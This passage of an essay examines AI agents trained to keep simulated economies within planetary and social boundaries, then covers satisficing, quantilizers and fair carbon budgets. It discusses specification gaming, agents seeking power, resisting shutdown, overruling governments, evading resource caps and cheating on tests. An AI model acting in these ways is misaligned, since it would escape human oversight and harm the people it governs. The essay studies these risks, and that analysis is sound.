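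The social minimum is cruder because AYS models total output but not individual people. A world in which one person owned everything could therefore meet it. Kittel and colleagues call their figure open to discussion and suggest that a refined version should model how output is distributed.

Without intervention, an AYS world ends up in either a green future or a fossil one. In the green future, excess carbon falls to zero while output and renewable knowledge grow for ever. In the fossil future, people stop using renewables, excess carbon settles at 350 billion tonnes and output stagnates at $48 trillion. From the starting point, the world moves towards the fossil future. An agent can change its course by halving the economy's basic growth rate, the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or both.

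### Two rewards, two futures

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained agents in AYS with two different rewards. One gave a point for every step the world spent inside both limits and nothing otherwise. The other gave more the further the world was from the limits.

A fully trained agent always reached the green future when it was rewarded for its distance from the boundaries. When it was rewarded for staying inside them, it sometimes reached that future and sometimes settled in a fossil-fuel economy just above the social minimum.

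In AYS, a steady fossil economy stays inside both limits only if it has between 290 and 345 billion tonnes of excess carbon. It produces about $0.14 trillion of output for each billion tonnes, which gives an output of $40 trillion to $48 trillion. To stay in that range, the agent has to hold the basic growth rate between about 2.5 and 2.95 per cent for ever. Carbon would settle above the limit at the usual 3 per cent, and output would fall to $24 trillion at 1.5 per cent. The agent can only switch the growth cut on or off, so it has to keep alternating to get a rate in between.

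This world economy is about a third smaller than at the start, or worse, and it can't return to renewables because the available taxes and subsidies are too weak to make them competitive again. Yet under the reward for staying within the limits, it scores as well as endless prosperity, since both earn one point a step. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the world would stay within the limits without the agent. In the green future, people could eventually switch the agent off and stay within them, while in the fossil future, switching it off would push carbon over the limit.

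The reward for distance avoided this trap by changing the goal. The agent earned more reward for every dollar above the social minimum and every tonne below the carbon limit, so it pursued unlimited output. This does no damage in AYS, where output requires energy but no land, metal or water, and renewables can supply any amount of energy. In a world where land, metal and water were also limited, an agent with the same reward could exceed all of those limits, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives would predict.

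The learning agent did find a route that a more conventional method had missed. Kittel and colleagues had searched AYS with an algorithm that divides the possible states of the world into a grid, and concluded that the world could not get from its starting point to a secure green future without breaking a limit. The agent's route broke neither limit. It cut growth and supported renewables at first, then relied mainly on renewables policy before output could fall below the minimum. If people had learned enough about renewables by then, the economy turned green. Otherwise, it ended up in the fossil future. So a path that one analysis rules out may still exist, at least in a model this simple.

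### A larger world with people in it

Strnad and colleagues also trained agents in a model with seven quantities, including temperature, population and the carbon held in plants and soil. This model's social minimum is closer to the doughnut's because it requires average consumption of $7,850 per person a year, rather than a total for the world. The agent could subsidise renewables, tax carbon and protect nature.

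The successful agents protected nature throughout and subsidised renewables most of the time. They delayed taxing carbon because an immediate tax would have pushed consumption below the minimum, and they dropped the tax once renewables had become cheap. Agents at an earlier stage of training often did nothing between years 20 and 60. With this approach, the world stayed inside the limits for decades but crossed the carbon limit more than a century after the start, so these agents would have passed an evaluation that stopped at year 100.

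After learning to avoid the late breach, the agents began to fail more often again as training continued. Strnad and colleagues suspect that the agents' limited memory had filled with the uneventful later years of successful runs, crowding out the early years when their choices mattered most.

Population in this model depends only on how much people consume. If *W* is yearly consumption per person in dollars, the population's growth rate is

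160*W* / (*W*² + 4,000,000) − 20 / *W*

The first term is births and the second is deaths. At the social minimum of $7,850, population grows by 1.7 per cent a year. At $20,000 it grows by 0.7 per cent, and it shrinks only if consumption falls below about $760. Population therefore always grows while an agent stays at or above the social minimum, and the agent can slow that growth only by making people richer.

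A smaller population would still make the agent's task easier, since output per person is higher when fewer people share it. But the agent has no policy that acts directly on births or deaths, and it would violate its social minimum long before poverty reduced the population. Because the equations already rule out the plan in Russell's thought experiment, where a machine gets rid of people to lower carbon dioxide, the results can't show whether the goal would have ruled it out too.

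### A carbon limit of 600

Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues later tried four learning algorithms and three rewards with AYS in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023). They set the limit on excess carbon at 600 billion tonnes instead of 345, without giving a reason. In the original model, 600 billion tonnes is the pre-industrial stock of carbon in the air, which people's emissions add to, so they may have confused the two quantities.

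An excess of 600 billion tonnes would mean twice as much carbon in the air as before industry. This one wrong number would also put the stagnant fossil economy, with its 350 billion tonnes of excess carbon and $48 trillion of output, inside both limits, which are supposed to prevent that outcome. An agent rewarded only for staying inside the limits could then leave the world there, do nothing and receive the full reward indefinitely.

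Wolf and colleagues didn't use that reward, so their agents had less to gain from the mistake. Their main reward increased with distance from the limits, and most of the agents learned to reach the green future. A second version penalized intervention, halving the agent's reward for any year in which it used one of its two policies and quartering it if it used both. The agent responded by intervening early and then as little as possible. A third version gave 1 for reaching the green future, subtracted 1 for breaking a limit and gave nothing in between. Agents learned less reliably with it because they received so little feedback along the way.

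In sample runs with one of the algorithms, the agents behaved alike under all three rewards for the first 50 years, using both policies about 75 per cent of the time and supporting renewables alone for the rest. Because of the limits and the economy, preferences had little effect until the danger had passed.

The starting point also mattered. The agents began with about 196 to 293 billion tonnes of excess carbon and $57 trillion to $86 trillion of output. They seemed certain to fail from some of these starting points, even with the looser carbon limit. The researchers attribute this to a growing economy's need for ever more energy, which people get from fossil fuels if they know too little about renewables.

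### Several agents, one atmosphere

Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, used several agents that could be rivals instead of a single agent in charge of the whole planet. Each agent had its own economy and its own knowledge of renewables, but all shared one atmosphere. The researchers returned to the carbon limit of 345 billion tonnes and counted a run as a success if it reached the green future.

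| Agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent, rewarded for distance from the limits | 88% |
| Eight agents with that reward and the same start | 90% |
| Eight agents with that reward and different starts | 94% |
| One agent with that reward, one that maximises output | 7% |

The groups of eight trained for longer than the single agent, so the small differences between the first three rows mean little. The fall to 7 per cent is the important result. The output-maximiser consistently supported renewables, which help its economy, but it had no reason to slow growth when that was needed to protect the atmosphere. The other agent couldn't compensate alone. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues paired that agent with one that maximised carbon, which they admit is slightly unrealistic, the carbon-maximiser overwhelmed its efforts.

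Cooperation also broke down between two agents with identical rewards when climate damage affected one less than the other. The less affected agent earned more, but the world reached the green future less often. In AYS, growth normally stops at 350 billion tonnes of excess carbon, but an economy that suffers only a quarter of the usual damage could keep growing until 1,400 billion tonnes. An agent with that much protection behaved almost like one that cared only about output, because little of the harm it was doing showed up in its own economy.

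This matters for any plan to give every country, or every country's AI system, the same goal that includes people. Rich countries can often protect themselves from damage they do to poorer ones. If each system learns from its own country's results, two systems with the same written goal may learn to pursue different things. A reward that counted damage to everyone might prevent this, but these experiments didn't test one.

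Rudd-Jones and colleagues also found a case of specification gaming. A simulation ended when the world reached the green future, broke a limit or ran out of time, so an agent rewarded each year for distance from the limits stopped receiving rewards when it succeeded. In some contests with a carbon-maximiser, it could have received more reward by holding its opponent back and never reaching the goal.

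Suppose an agent earns 0.6 points a year on the way to the green future and could arrive after 50 years, in a simulation that lasts up to 200 years. If the simulation ends on arrival, the agent collects 30 points by succeeding and 120 by staying just short. If the researchers also credit it with 1 point for each of the 150 years after arrival, succeeding brings 180 points and becomes the better choice. Rudd-Jones and colleagues addressed the problem by counting discounted future rewards. Strnad's team had already credited agents that settled early with estimated rewards for the remaining years. The fix is easy once somebody notices the problem. But the error lay in the rule for when to stop counting, not in either limit, and a debate about planetary boundaries would be unlikely to cover that rule.

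### A score for the doughnut

*Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (Vrizzi and O'Neill, 2025) is a more recent attempt to score the doughnut itself. It uses a world with one environmental and one social indicator, which depend on how much people consume and how efficiently they use resources. Each indicator gets a positive mark if it is on the right side of its threshold and a negative one if it isn't. If both marks are positive, the score is their weighted average. Otherwise, it is the sum of only the weighted negative marks.

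This rule stops a healthy environment from making up for poverty. With equal weights, a plan that scores 0.6 for the environment and −0.1 for people gets −0.05 overall, and a higher environmental score would not raise that total. An agent can get a positive overall score only by fixing both problems.

Once both marks are positive, trade-offs between them are possible again. A plan with 0.5 for the environment and 0.01 for people scores 0.255, while a plan with 0.2 for each scores 0.2. An agent would choose the first, which leaves people barely above the minimum. Vrizzi and O'Neill acknowledge that their score is not strictly consistent with the doughnut, in which a better result on one indicator can't make up for a worse one on another. They are exploring alternatives.

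The marks are also averages over time, so later plenty can make up for earlier hunger, as in the two-state world. If people spend three years 0.2 below the social threshold and then seven years 0.2 above it, the average is 0.08 above the threshold, and the plan counts as staying within the doughnut.

Vrizzi and O'Neill found that only about 9 per cent of the possible combinations of consumption and efficiency met both thresholds. They trained a classifier to find these combinations. It was right 97 per cent of the time, but a program that always answered "outside the doughnut" would be right 91 per cent of the time. The classifier did locate the right region, which it placed at efficiency above about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and consumption between about 0.19 and 0.38. A learning agent then reached the doughnut from a distant starting point, going around obstacles the researchers had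 placed in its path.

The two researchers now want to apply these methods to COMPASS, a much larger economic model that covers many of the doughnut's indicators. COMPASS would be a harder test because it has many more ways to improve one indicator while worsening another.

### What the agents couldn't do

All these agents chose from a short list of policies that a government might consider. None could drive slum-dwellers out of a city, close a newspaper or let poor people die to improve an average, so the fact that none did is no evidence that the goal would prevent such things. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) uses Strnad's experiment as an example of how the people who define an agent's actions also decide which policies it can recommend.

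The agents also could not tamper with their measurements. The simulation calculated each reward from the true state of the world, so an agent could lower the carbon reading only by lowering the carbon itself. Strnad and colleagues did test an agent with random errors in its readings, a much milder problem than errors the agent can choose. The random errors greatly reduced its success in the larger model, although it could manage without seeing the carbon figures at all if it trained for longer.

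These learners were also very simple. Strnad's team could train one on an ordinary laptop in an hour or two, and it had no information about what its designers meant by a limit. A current language model would recognise a permanently stagnant fossil economy as a bad reading of "stay within planetary boundaries". None of these experiments tested whether such a model would still avoid that outcome after heavy training on the same reward.

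Larger simulations would remove some of these restrictions but create new problems. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* that one economic model of this type has 4,000 variables, while learning methods struggle with more than about 100. They also warn that a policy can be only as valid as the simulator used to develop it, and that current simulators may be least reliable around tipping points, where a mistake would do the most harm.

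It may be easier to confirm that a path is bad than that it is the best. Learning agents might therefore be more useful for testing targets than for carrying them out. Researchers could give an agent a proposed set of limits and see whether it finds worlds that score acceptably but that nobody would want. Strnad's agent found one such world by accident, the shrunken fossil economy, and the designers could then add a limit to exclude it before anyone used the target in the real world.

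## Does asking for enough rather than the most make the goal safe?

The learning agent that settled for a shrunken fossil economy had met its reward's only requirement, to stay within the limits. O'Neill and colleagues, who propose the doughnut as a goal for AI, worry more about systems that always pursue more. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. They blame optimisation for the danger and recommend satisficing instead, which means seeking an outcome that is good enough on every count rather than the best on any.

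The doughnut suits this approach because it is a list of thresholds. O'Neill and colleagues take satisficing to mean meeting all the thresholds together, without pushing any single objective to the extreme or letting one substitute for another. Spare electricity, for example, can't make up for missing food. They find a paperclip-style disaster harder to imagine from an AI told to get humanity into the doughnut than from one told to maximise gross domestic product (GDP).

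They also argue that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train it to pursue growth as a goal. They infer this from the incentives of the companies involved, which are weak evidence because a company can pursue profit without giving its models that aim.

The comparison with GDP is persuasive because GDP has no upper limit and can rise while people go hungry and the climate gets worse. But a goal can be much safer than maximising GDP and still be dangerous.

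### Simon's administrators

Satisficing began as a description of how people make decisions. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces it to *Administrative Behavior*, a 1947 book in which the social scientist Herbert Simon questioned the view that administrators maximise. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon later criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Real people have a standard for what is acceptable, called an aspiration level, and look for an option that meets it.

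A person who rents the first adequate flat does little harm, partly because they can view only a few. An AI that could compare millions of plans might do more harm, even if it too settled for one that was good enough.

The theory also predicts restlessness when the standard is out of reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learner that values each action as follows:

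value = share of past trials × (average reward − aspiration level)

Suppose two actions both earn 0.6 on average, and the learner has used one in 80 per cent of trials and the other in 20 per cent. With an aspiration level of 0.5, their values are 0.08 and 0.02, so the learner stays with the familiar action. With a level of 0.7, the values are −0.08 and −0.02, so it switches to the less familiar one. As it uses that action more, the action's value falls too, so the learner keeps switching between the two.

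Humanity is outside both rings of the doughnut, so an agent with the doughnut as its standard would start in this state of continual searching. The paper also examines a learner that adjusts its aspiration level to what it observes. That would reduce the searching, but an agent that lowered its standard whenever it fell short could end up accepting that people go hungry.

### A finish line

A bounded target removes the reward for endless expansion. Once everyone is above the social foundation and every pressure is below the ecological ceiling, another power station or trillion dollars of output adds nothing to the score, whereas a GDP maximiser would always gain from building more.

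Asking for enough rather than the most makes the goal safer only once the world is inside the doughnut. Until then, an agent may have as much reason to gather resources as a maximiser does. In the best available simulations, several boundaries remain crossed in 2100, so this stage could last longer than a century.

The agent may not stop when it reaches the line either. Suppose it scores 1 if the world meets every threshold and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is then the probability that the world meets them all, so it still has something to maximise even though the target is bounded. *General agents contain world models* (2025) likewise defines an optimal agent for pass-or-fail goals as one that maximises the probability of success.

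| Plan | Chance of reaching the doughnut |
|---|---|
| Advise governments | 90% |
| Also monitor every farm and factory | 95% |
| Also overrule governments that resist | 99% |

An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 90 per cent chance of success could choose the first plan, while one that maximises that chance would choose the last and then look for a better one.

*Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book, describes an AI that has to make just ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. An AI given the doughnut as its goal would have far more to check, since the doughnut covers billions of people and the whole of the Earth's surface.

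### Staying there for ever

People would want the world to reach the doughnut and stay in it. The next table shows the chance of staying without a break if the risk of leaving is the same every year.

| Risk of leaving each year | Chance of staying 100 years | Chance of staying 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Even an agent content with a 90 per cent chance of keeping the world in the doughnut for a century would have to cut the yearly risk of leaving it to about 0.1 per cent. For a thousand years, the risk would have to be about 0.01 per cent. If "for ever" is meant literally, any fixed yearly risk eventually makes failure certain, so the agent would have to keep pushing the risk towards zero. Wars, elections and changes in what people want to eat could all take the world out of the doughnut, so even a satisficer has a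 reason to control people if the horizon is long enough.

The goal may also give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that for any goal that needs the agent to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely. This depends on whether the world needs the agent's help to stay in the doughnut. If clean energy and fair institutions would keep it there on their own, the agent would lose little by being switched off.

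A deadline would help, because an agent scored only on conditions on 31 December 2050 has nothing to gain from controlling anyone in 2051. But it would also have no reason to leave behind a world that could stay in the doughnut.

### Would such an agent seek power?

An agent can have a reason to seek power and still not seek it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) comes closest to a general prediction that agents will. It uses the video game Pac-Man as an illustration, in which the player can either be killed by a nearby ghost or survive and reach an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser survives under four of the six, because two of the three outcomes require being alive.

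A satisficer is no more likely to stay harmless than a maximiser. If it accepts any outcome worth at least 5 and picks at random among those, it dies half the time under four of the six assignments and never under the other two. On average it survives two times in three, the same as the maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli prove that similar tendencies hold for a wide range of decision rules, as long as changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Staying alive and keeping options open are useful for most goals, so most settings lead the agent to do both.

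This result is based on counting possible goals, but the doughnut is one particular goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent doing whatever it takes to get it. He would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict catastrophe, one has to show that an agent would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to achieve its goal.

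The doughnut gets some support from this argument because it contains many goals, including political voice. An agent that abolished elections would worsen the autocracy indicator. But the protection is weak because that indicator classifies governments, and a country could keep its elections and its classification while an AI made most of the important decisions.

Thorstad also thinks that capable systems will understand instructions too well to follow them in absurd ways. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do after being trained heavily to meet a target. Some current agents also cheat in more than half of test cases.

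*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between these two. It proves that no general notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face, so knowing that power is useful often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. It helps more when the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that books flights never gets that chance, but one asked to keep 8 billion people and nine Earth-system processes within limits might, so the doughnut is a riskier goal to give an AI than its modest aims suggest.

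### Which of the acceptable plans?

A goal of "good enough" rules out some plans but doesn't rank the rest. Suppose two plans would end hunger and bring fertiliser use within its limit. One pays herders to learn new trades, and the other drives them off their land and feeds them in towns. If both meet every threshold, they are equally acceptable under the doughnut. An agent that takes the cheapest acceptable plan, or the first one it finds, might choose the evictions.

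O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing is more than meeting minimums and then stopping. But they don't give a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, and the agent's safety depends on that rule.

An agent that seeks only enough might accept a plan to build a maximiser. The online essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that this could be the easiest way to reach its target, and a reader's comment below the essay gives an example. An agent needs an expected prize of 9 from a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it is offered 9 but can refuse and get 10 instead. Its expected prize reaches 9 only if it plans to take the 10.

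A satisficer would accept the 9, because 9 is enough. Its expected prize before the toss is therefore 8.5, the average of 8 and 9, and this is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for 10, so its expected prize is 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser before the game begins.

Other readers objected that an agent already above its target has no reason to change, and that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9. Both objections are right, but the doughnut agent starts below its target. Once the thresholds were met, it would also have little reason to care what a maximiser did.

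The discussion bears on non-substitutable thresholds too. Someone suggested that an agent with several targets would be safer, since maximising one could ruin the others. The essay's author replied that several targets can become one if the agent looks only at the worst margin:

score = the smallest of (result − threshold)

If food is 5 points above its threshold, housing 2 above and schooling 1 below, a score set by the lowest of these is −1, and extra food can't raise it. All the thresholds are met when the score is zero or more. This score fully satisfies non-substitutability, but an agent could still maximise it without limit.

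The first reader answered that human concerns are connected, so the more of them a target includes, the harder it is to meet them all while ruining something left out. A plan that gives everyone food, schooling, a friend to rely on and a say in government would probably protect much else too. This is the strongest argument for the doughnut's long list of indicators, but it rests on a hope about how the world works, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes conditions under which that hope fails.

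### Quantilizers

One way to choose among good plans is to pick partly at random. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a paper on quantilizers, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a list of actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from a top share, such as the top 10 per cent.

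*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody has inspected every apple. Someone who searches the heap for an extreme may keep finding the rotten one.

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely government plans, and the highest-scoring one is a disaster that exploits a flaw in the target.

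| Method | Chance of the disaster in one choice | Chance over 50 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any plan at random | 0.1% | 5% |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1% | 39% |
| Pick from the top 1% | 10% | 99% |
| Pick the highest score | 100% | 100% |

Taylor proved that the expected harm from picking from the top 10 per cent is at most ten times that of following the base distribution, and at most a hundred times for the top 1 per cent. The final column shows why this bound offers less protection when an agent governs for decades. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where quantilizers work poorly.

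The approach also needs a base distribution that people trust, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. This is a serious problem for the doughnut, because no country has met its people's needs within environmental limits. The best tenth of ordinary government plans would probably leave the world outside the doughnut. If only one plan in 10,000 would succeed, the agent would have to pick from the top 0.01 per cent, and the guarantee would allow up to 10,000 times the usual harm.

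Quantilizers may be less likely than satisficers to build a maximiser or seize power, because they draw their actions from a base distribution of human behaviour in which both are rare, but they could still do either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules in its work on retargetable agents.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. It requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without one, the base distribution may look harmless on average because some plans do great good that the score doesn't count and others do great harm. A quantilizer might pick mostly from the harmful ones. The doughnut leaves out things that a plan could improve or harm, such as cultural rights, so it is hard to be sure the guarantee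 would apply.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. Ordinary agents gamed the reward in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better each time. A quantilizer that copied the top 1 per cent of attempts also did much better at hopping than an agent that simply imitated human players. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task covered by a theoretical guarantee.

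Google DeepMind is sceptical for a different reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects agents that optimise less strongly to perform significantly worse at everything, too great a loss for the method to be worthwhile. It considers it more promising to train an agent only on outcomes within a short period, with people approving its steps. In tests on language model agents, this prevented some cheating that took several steps to set up. Carbon policy takes decades to show results, so people would have to judge the long-term effects that such an agent wasn't trained to consider.

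### Aspiration-based agents

Another group of designs doesn't use a score. Jobst Heitzig leads a project on such designs, SatisfIA, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is a set of acceptable results, such as buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines fruit and money into a single number, although whoever writes the instruction still decides that a euro is an acceptable price.

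At each step, the agent works out which average results are still possible after each action. It picks an action fairly freely, and if that action would take the average outside the acceptable set, the agent mixes it with others that pull the average back. Suppose a village should receive exactly 10 tonnes of grain, and the agent can send a ship carrying 14 tonnes or one carrying 4. If it sends the large ship with a probability of 60 per cent, the average is

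0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10

The agent has fulfilled its instruction, yet the village has a 40 per cent chance of getting 4 tonnes and going hungry. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep results close to the average. Their method also accepts goals stated as probabilities, such as at least a 95 per cent chance that the village receives 10 tonnes or more. That goal would require the large ship nearly every time.

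Because the agent is free to choose among actions, it can also follow safety rules. It can avoid situations where it could throw the world into disorder, by malfunction or on purpose, and it can stay close to what people usually do. Dima and colleagues advise against optimising these rules too, and would have the agent choose at random with a bias towards safer actions. This addresses the gap O'Neill and colleagues leave, because the agent has a rule for choosing among acceptable plans and gets no reward for extra certainty.

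The method guarantees that the agent fulfils its goal on average, but only if the goal is possible. The doughnut may not be, in which case people might have to agree on a looser set of acceptable results. The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows every state the world can be in and the probability of each change. The published experiments used small, randomly generated worlds with two actions at each step, which are far simpler than a planet. They tested only how quickly the method finds the reference plans it needs, so they don't show whether the safety rules would prevent harm.

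### Safeguards outside the objective

O'Neill and colleagues rely on more than satisficing. Many of their proposals would restrict AI systems and the companies that build them, whatever goal a system has.

One is a resource cap, a physical limit on the energy or materials that people or companies may use. For AI, it could limit the electricity data centres use or the amount of computing. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps mainly to protect the environment, but caps could also restrain an agent that would otherwise fill another thousand data centres to become slightly more certain of success. The agent would still have a reason to evade the cap, so it must be unable to interfere with enforcement. Caps in one country might also move data centres to another.

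They would also favour tools over agents. A tool helps people solve a particular problem, while an agent makes decisions on their behalf. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. This preference seems to conflict with their idea of an AI tasked with getting humanity into the doughnut, which sounds like a job for an agent. Elsewhere in the paper they describe a safer arrangement, in which AI tools offer a range of sustainable policies and the public debates them and votes.

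In that arrangement, the doughnut is a test that people apply to proposals. A citizens' assembly shown the plan to evict the herders could reject it even though it meets every threshold, and even if no one foresaw it when writing the target. But people can reject a plan only if they notice what is wrong with it, and a tool that searches for plans with the best scores may find ones whose harm is hard to see. Voters also may not have time to study a plan with thousands of steps.

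O'Neill and colleagues' most ambitious proposals are about ownership. They want the leading AI laboratories to become non-profits under collective ownership, or governments to take over AI development, perhaps through an international institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. They cite research suggesting that democratically owned and non-profit businesses are more likely to meet people's real needs, but that research is about businesses in general. A publicly owned laboratory could still give an AI a badly written target, and a single institution controlling the most capable systems would hold a great deal of power. However, a publicly owned laboratory would have less reason to race, so it could keep an AI slow enough for people to check and correct.

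## Whose interests do the thresholds reflect, and who sets them?

A citizens' assembly could reject a cruel plan that met every threshold in the doughnut, but it would still be judging plans by thresholds other people chose. Doughnut Economics' *What is the Doughnut?* explains that the twelve social dimensions come from priorities the world's governments agreed in the Sustainable Development Goals. Scientists defined the ecological ceiling, and no government or electorate voted on it. A global ceiling also doesn't settle how much each country may use, or whether people should set anything aside for other species.

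### Dividing a global limit

Carbon dioxide is the clearest case. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates that people can emit another 130 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. They emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, so the budget will probably run out in 2029. For an 83 per cent chance, the budget is 30 billion tonnes, less than a year's emissions.

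The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and emits about 5 billion tonnes a year, or 12 per cent of the total. Since 1990 it has emitted about 200 billion of the roughly 1,100 billion tonnes that the world has released from fossil fuels. Its income per person is more than three times the world average. With these rounded figures, the country's share of the 130 billion tonnes depends on the rule as follows:

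| Sharing rule | Calculation | US allowance, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to present emissions | 12% of 130 | 15.6 |
| Equal share per person | 4% of 130 | 5.2 |
| Equal share per person, reduced in line with income | 5.2 / 3 | at most 1.7 |
| Equal share per country | 130 / 200 | 0.65 |
| Equal share per person of everything since 1990 | 4% of 1,230, minus 200 | −151 |

The most generous rule gives the United States an allowance of about three years of its present emissions, and equal shares per person give it about one year. If equal shares per person had applied since 1990, the country would already have exceeded its share by about 30 years of present emissions. An equal share per country, which treats all sovereign states alike, would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same allowance as the United States. In practice, sovereignty means that each government decides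 for itself, as under the Paris Agreement.

*Sharing the emission budget* traces the rules to different ideas of justice. Equal shares reflect equality. Rules based on ability to pay and historical responsibility give priority to the worse off. Putting the emissions people need for survival ahead of luxuries reflects the idea that everyone should have enough. Sharing in proportion to present emissions, known as grandfathering, fits none of these ideas because it gives the largest shares to the largest emitters.

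Defining "enough" also requires thresholds. *Current aviation roadmaps are not within planetary boundaries* applies the idea of "enough" to flying, and starts by picking countries that combine reasonable development with modest environmental damage. The researchers required a Human Development Index above 0.7, a carbon footprint below 5 tonnes per person and an ecological footprint under a set limit. They had relaxed the thresholds to these levels so that enough countries would pass, and 24 did.

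Weber, Brunner and Knutti (2026), in *Tracking country-level mitigation progress using NGHGI-consistent carbon budgets*, applied many such rules to most of the world's countries. They treat five of the rules as fair, all of which count past emissions or wealth since 1990. Under those five, the United States had used up its share for 1.5°C by around 2000. Nigeria still had an allowance in 2022 under every rule, and so did China, except under rules that gave a lot of weight to its economic capacity since 1990.

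Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025), in *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions*, counted emissions of all greenhouse gases, starting from 1850 in their main case. They found that China used up its share in 2021. South Korea still had 52 per cent of its share in 1990 but had used it up by 2006. Li and colleagues also tried starting in 1990, because some people think countries are less to blame for emissions from before the harm was widely understood. Between 84 and 90 countries had used up their shares by 2021, depending on the rule. The paper leaves out grandfathering because researchers don't regard it as a fair basis for sharing.

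Grandfathering can still enter indirectly, because many studies of fair shares start each country's emissions path from its present emissions. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, show that this rewards past inaction, and that the reward grows with each update. Suppose two countries of the same size both emitted 10 units a year, and one has since cut its emissions to 6. If both must now reach zero in a straight line over 20 years, the country that made no cuts may emit 100 units in total and the other only 60.

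A country can't take back 151 billion tonnes, so a negative allowance mostly means paying for cuts elsewhere. Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, estimate that fair shares would require international payments of $0.5 trillion to $7.4 trillion in 2030. They find that judgments about fairness strongly affect a country's allowance in the short run, but that the choice of temperature target and cuts in other greenhouse gases matter more later.

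The size of a carbon budget also depends on accounting rules. Forests grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide, and climate scientists treat the carbon this removes as a natural sink. National inventories mostly count it as the country's own removal if the land is classified as managed, and the largest countries classify most or all of their land that way. The difference is 5 to 7 billion tonnes a year. When Weber and colleagues adjusted the 2024 budget for 1.5°C to match national accounts, which also leave out fuel for international flights and shipping, it fell from about 205 billion tonnes to 109 billion. An optimiser working for one country could therefore lower that country's reported emissions by reclassifying wild forest as managed.

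An optimiser told only to keep the world within 130 billion tonnes of emissions would have no rule for sharing that budget. If a poor farmer would give up a tonne for $20 and a frequent flyer would want $200, an optimiser that minimised cost would pay farmers to cut first. Everyone might agree to the deal, but the farmers would accept the low price because they are poor. The distribution of income would then determine who gives up emissions, even though nobody wrote that into the goal.

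### Experts and the people their limits bind

Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, point out that 29 experts, nearly all of them natural scientists, wrote the 2009 planetary boundaries proposal. None came from the global South, and the group did not systematically consult governments or civil society.

Biermann and Kim are most concerned about the difference between a target and a boundary. When a government sets a maximum level of pollution for a lake, it weighs clean water against other needs, and voters can hold it responsible. If scientists describe the same level as a natural boundary, experts decide the number and politicians only have to make sure that nobody crosses it.

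The limits also affect countries differently. Under the land boundary, the world should keep at least 75 per cent of its original forest. European countries turned much of theirs into farmland centuries ago. The boundary grandfathers that clearing, as happens with carbon emissions, so the burden of protecting what is left falls mainly on countries that still have forests.

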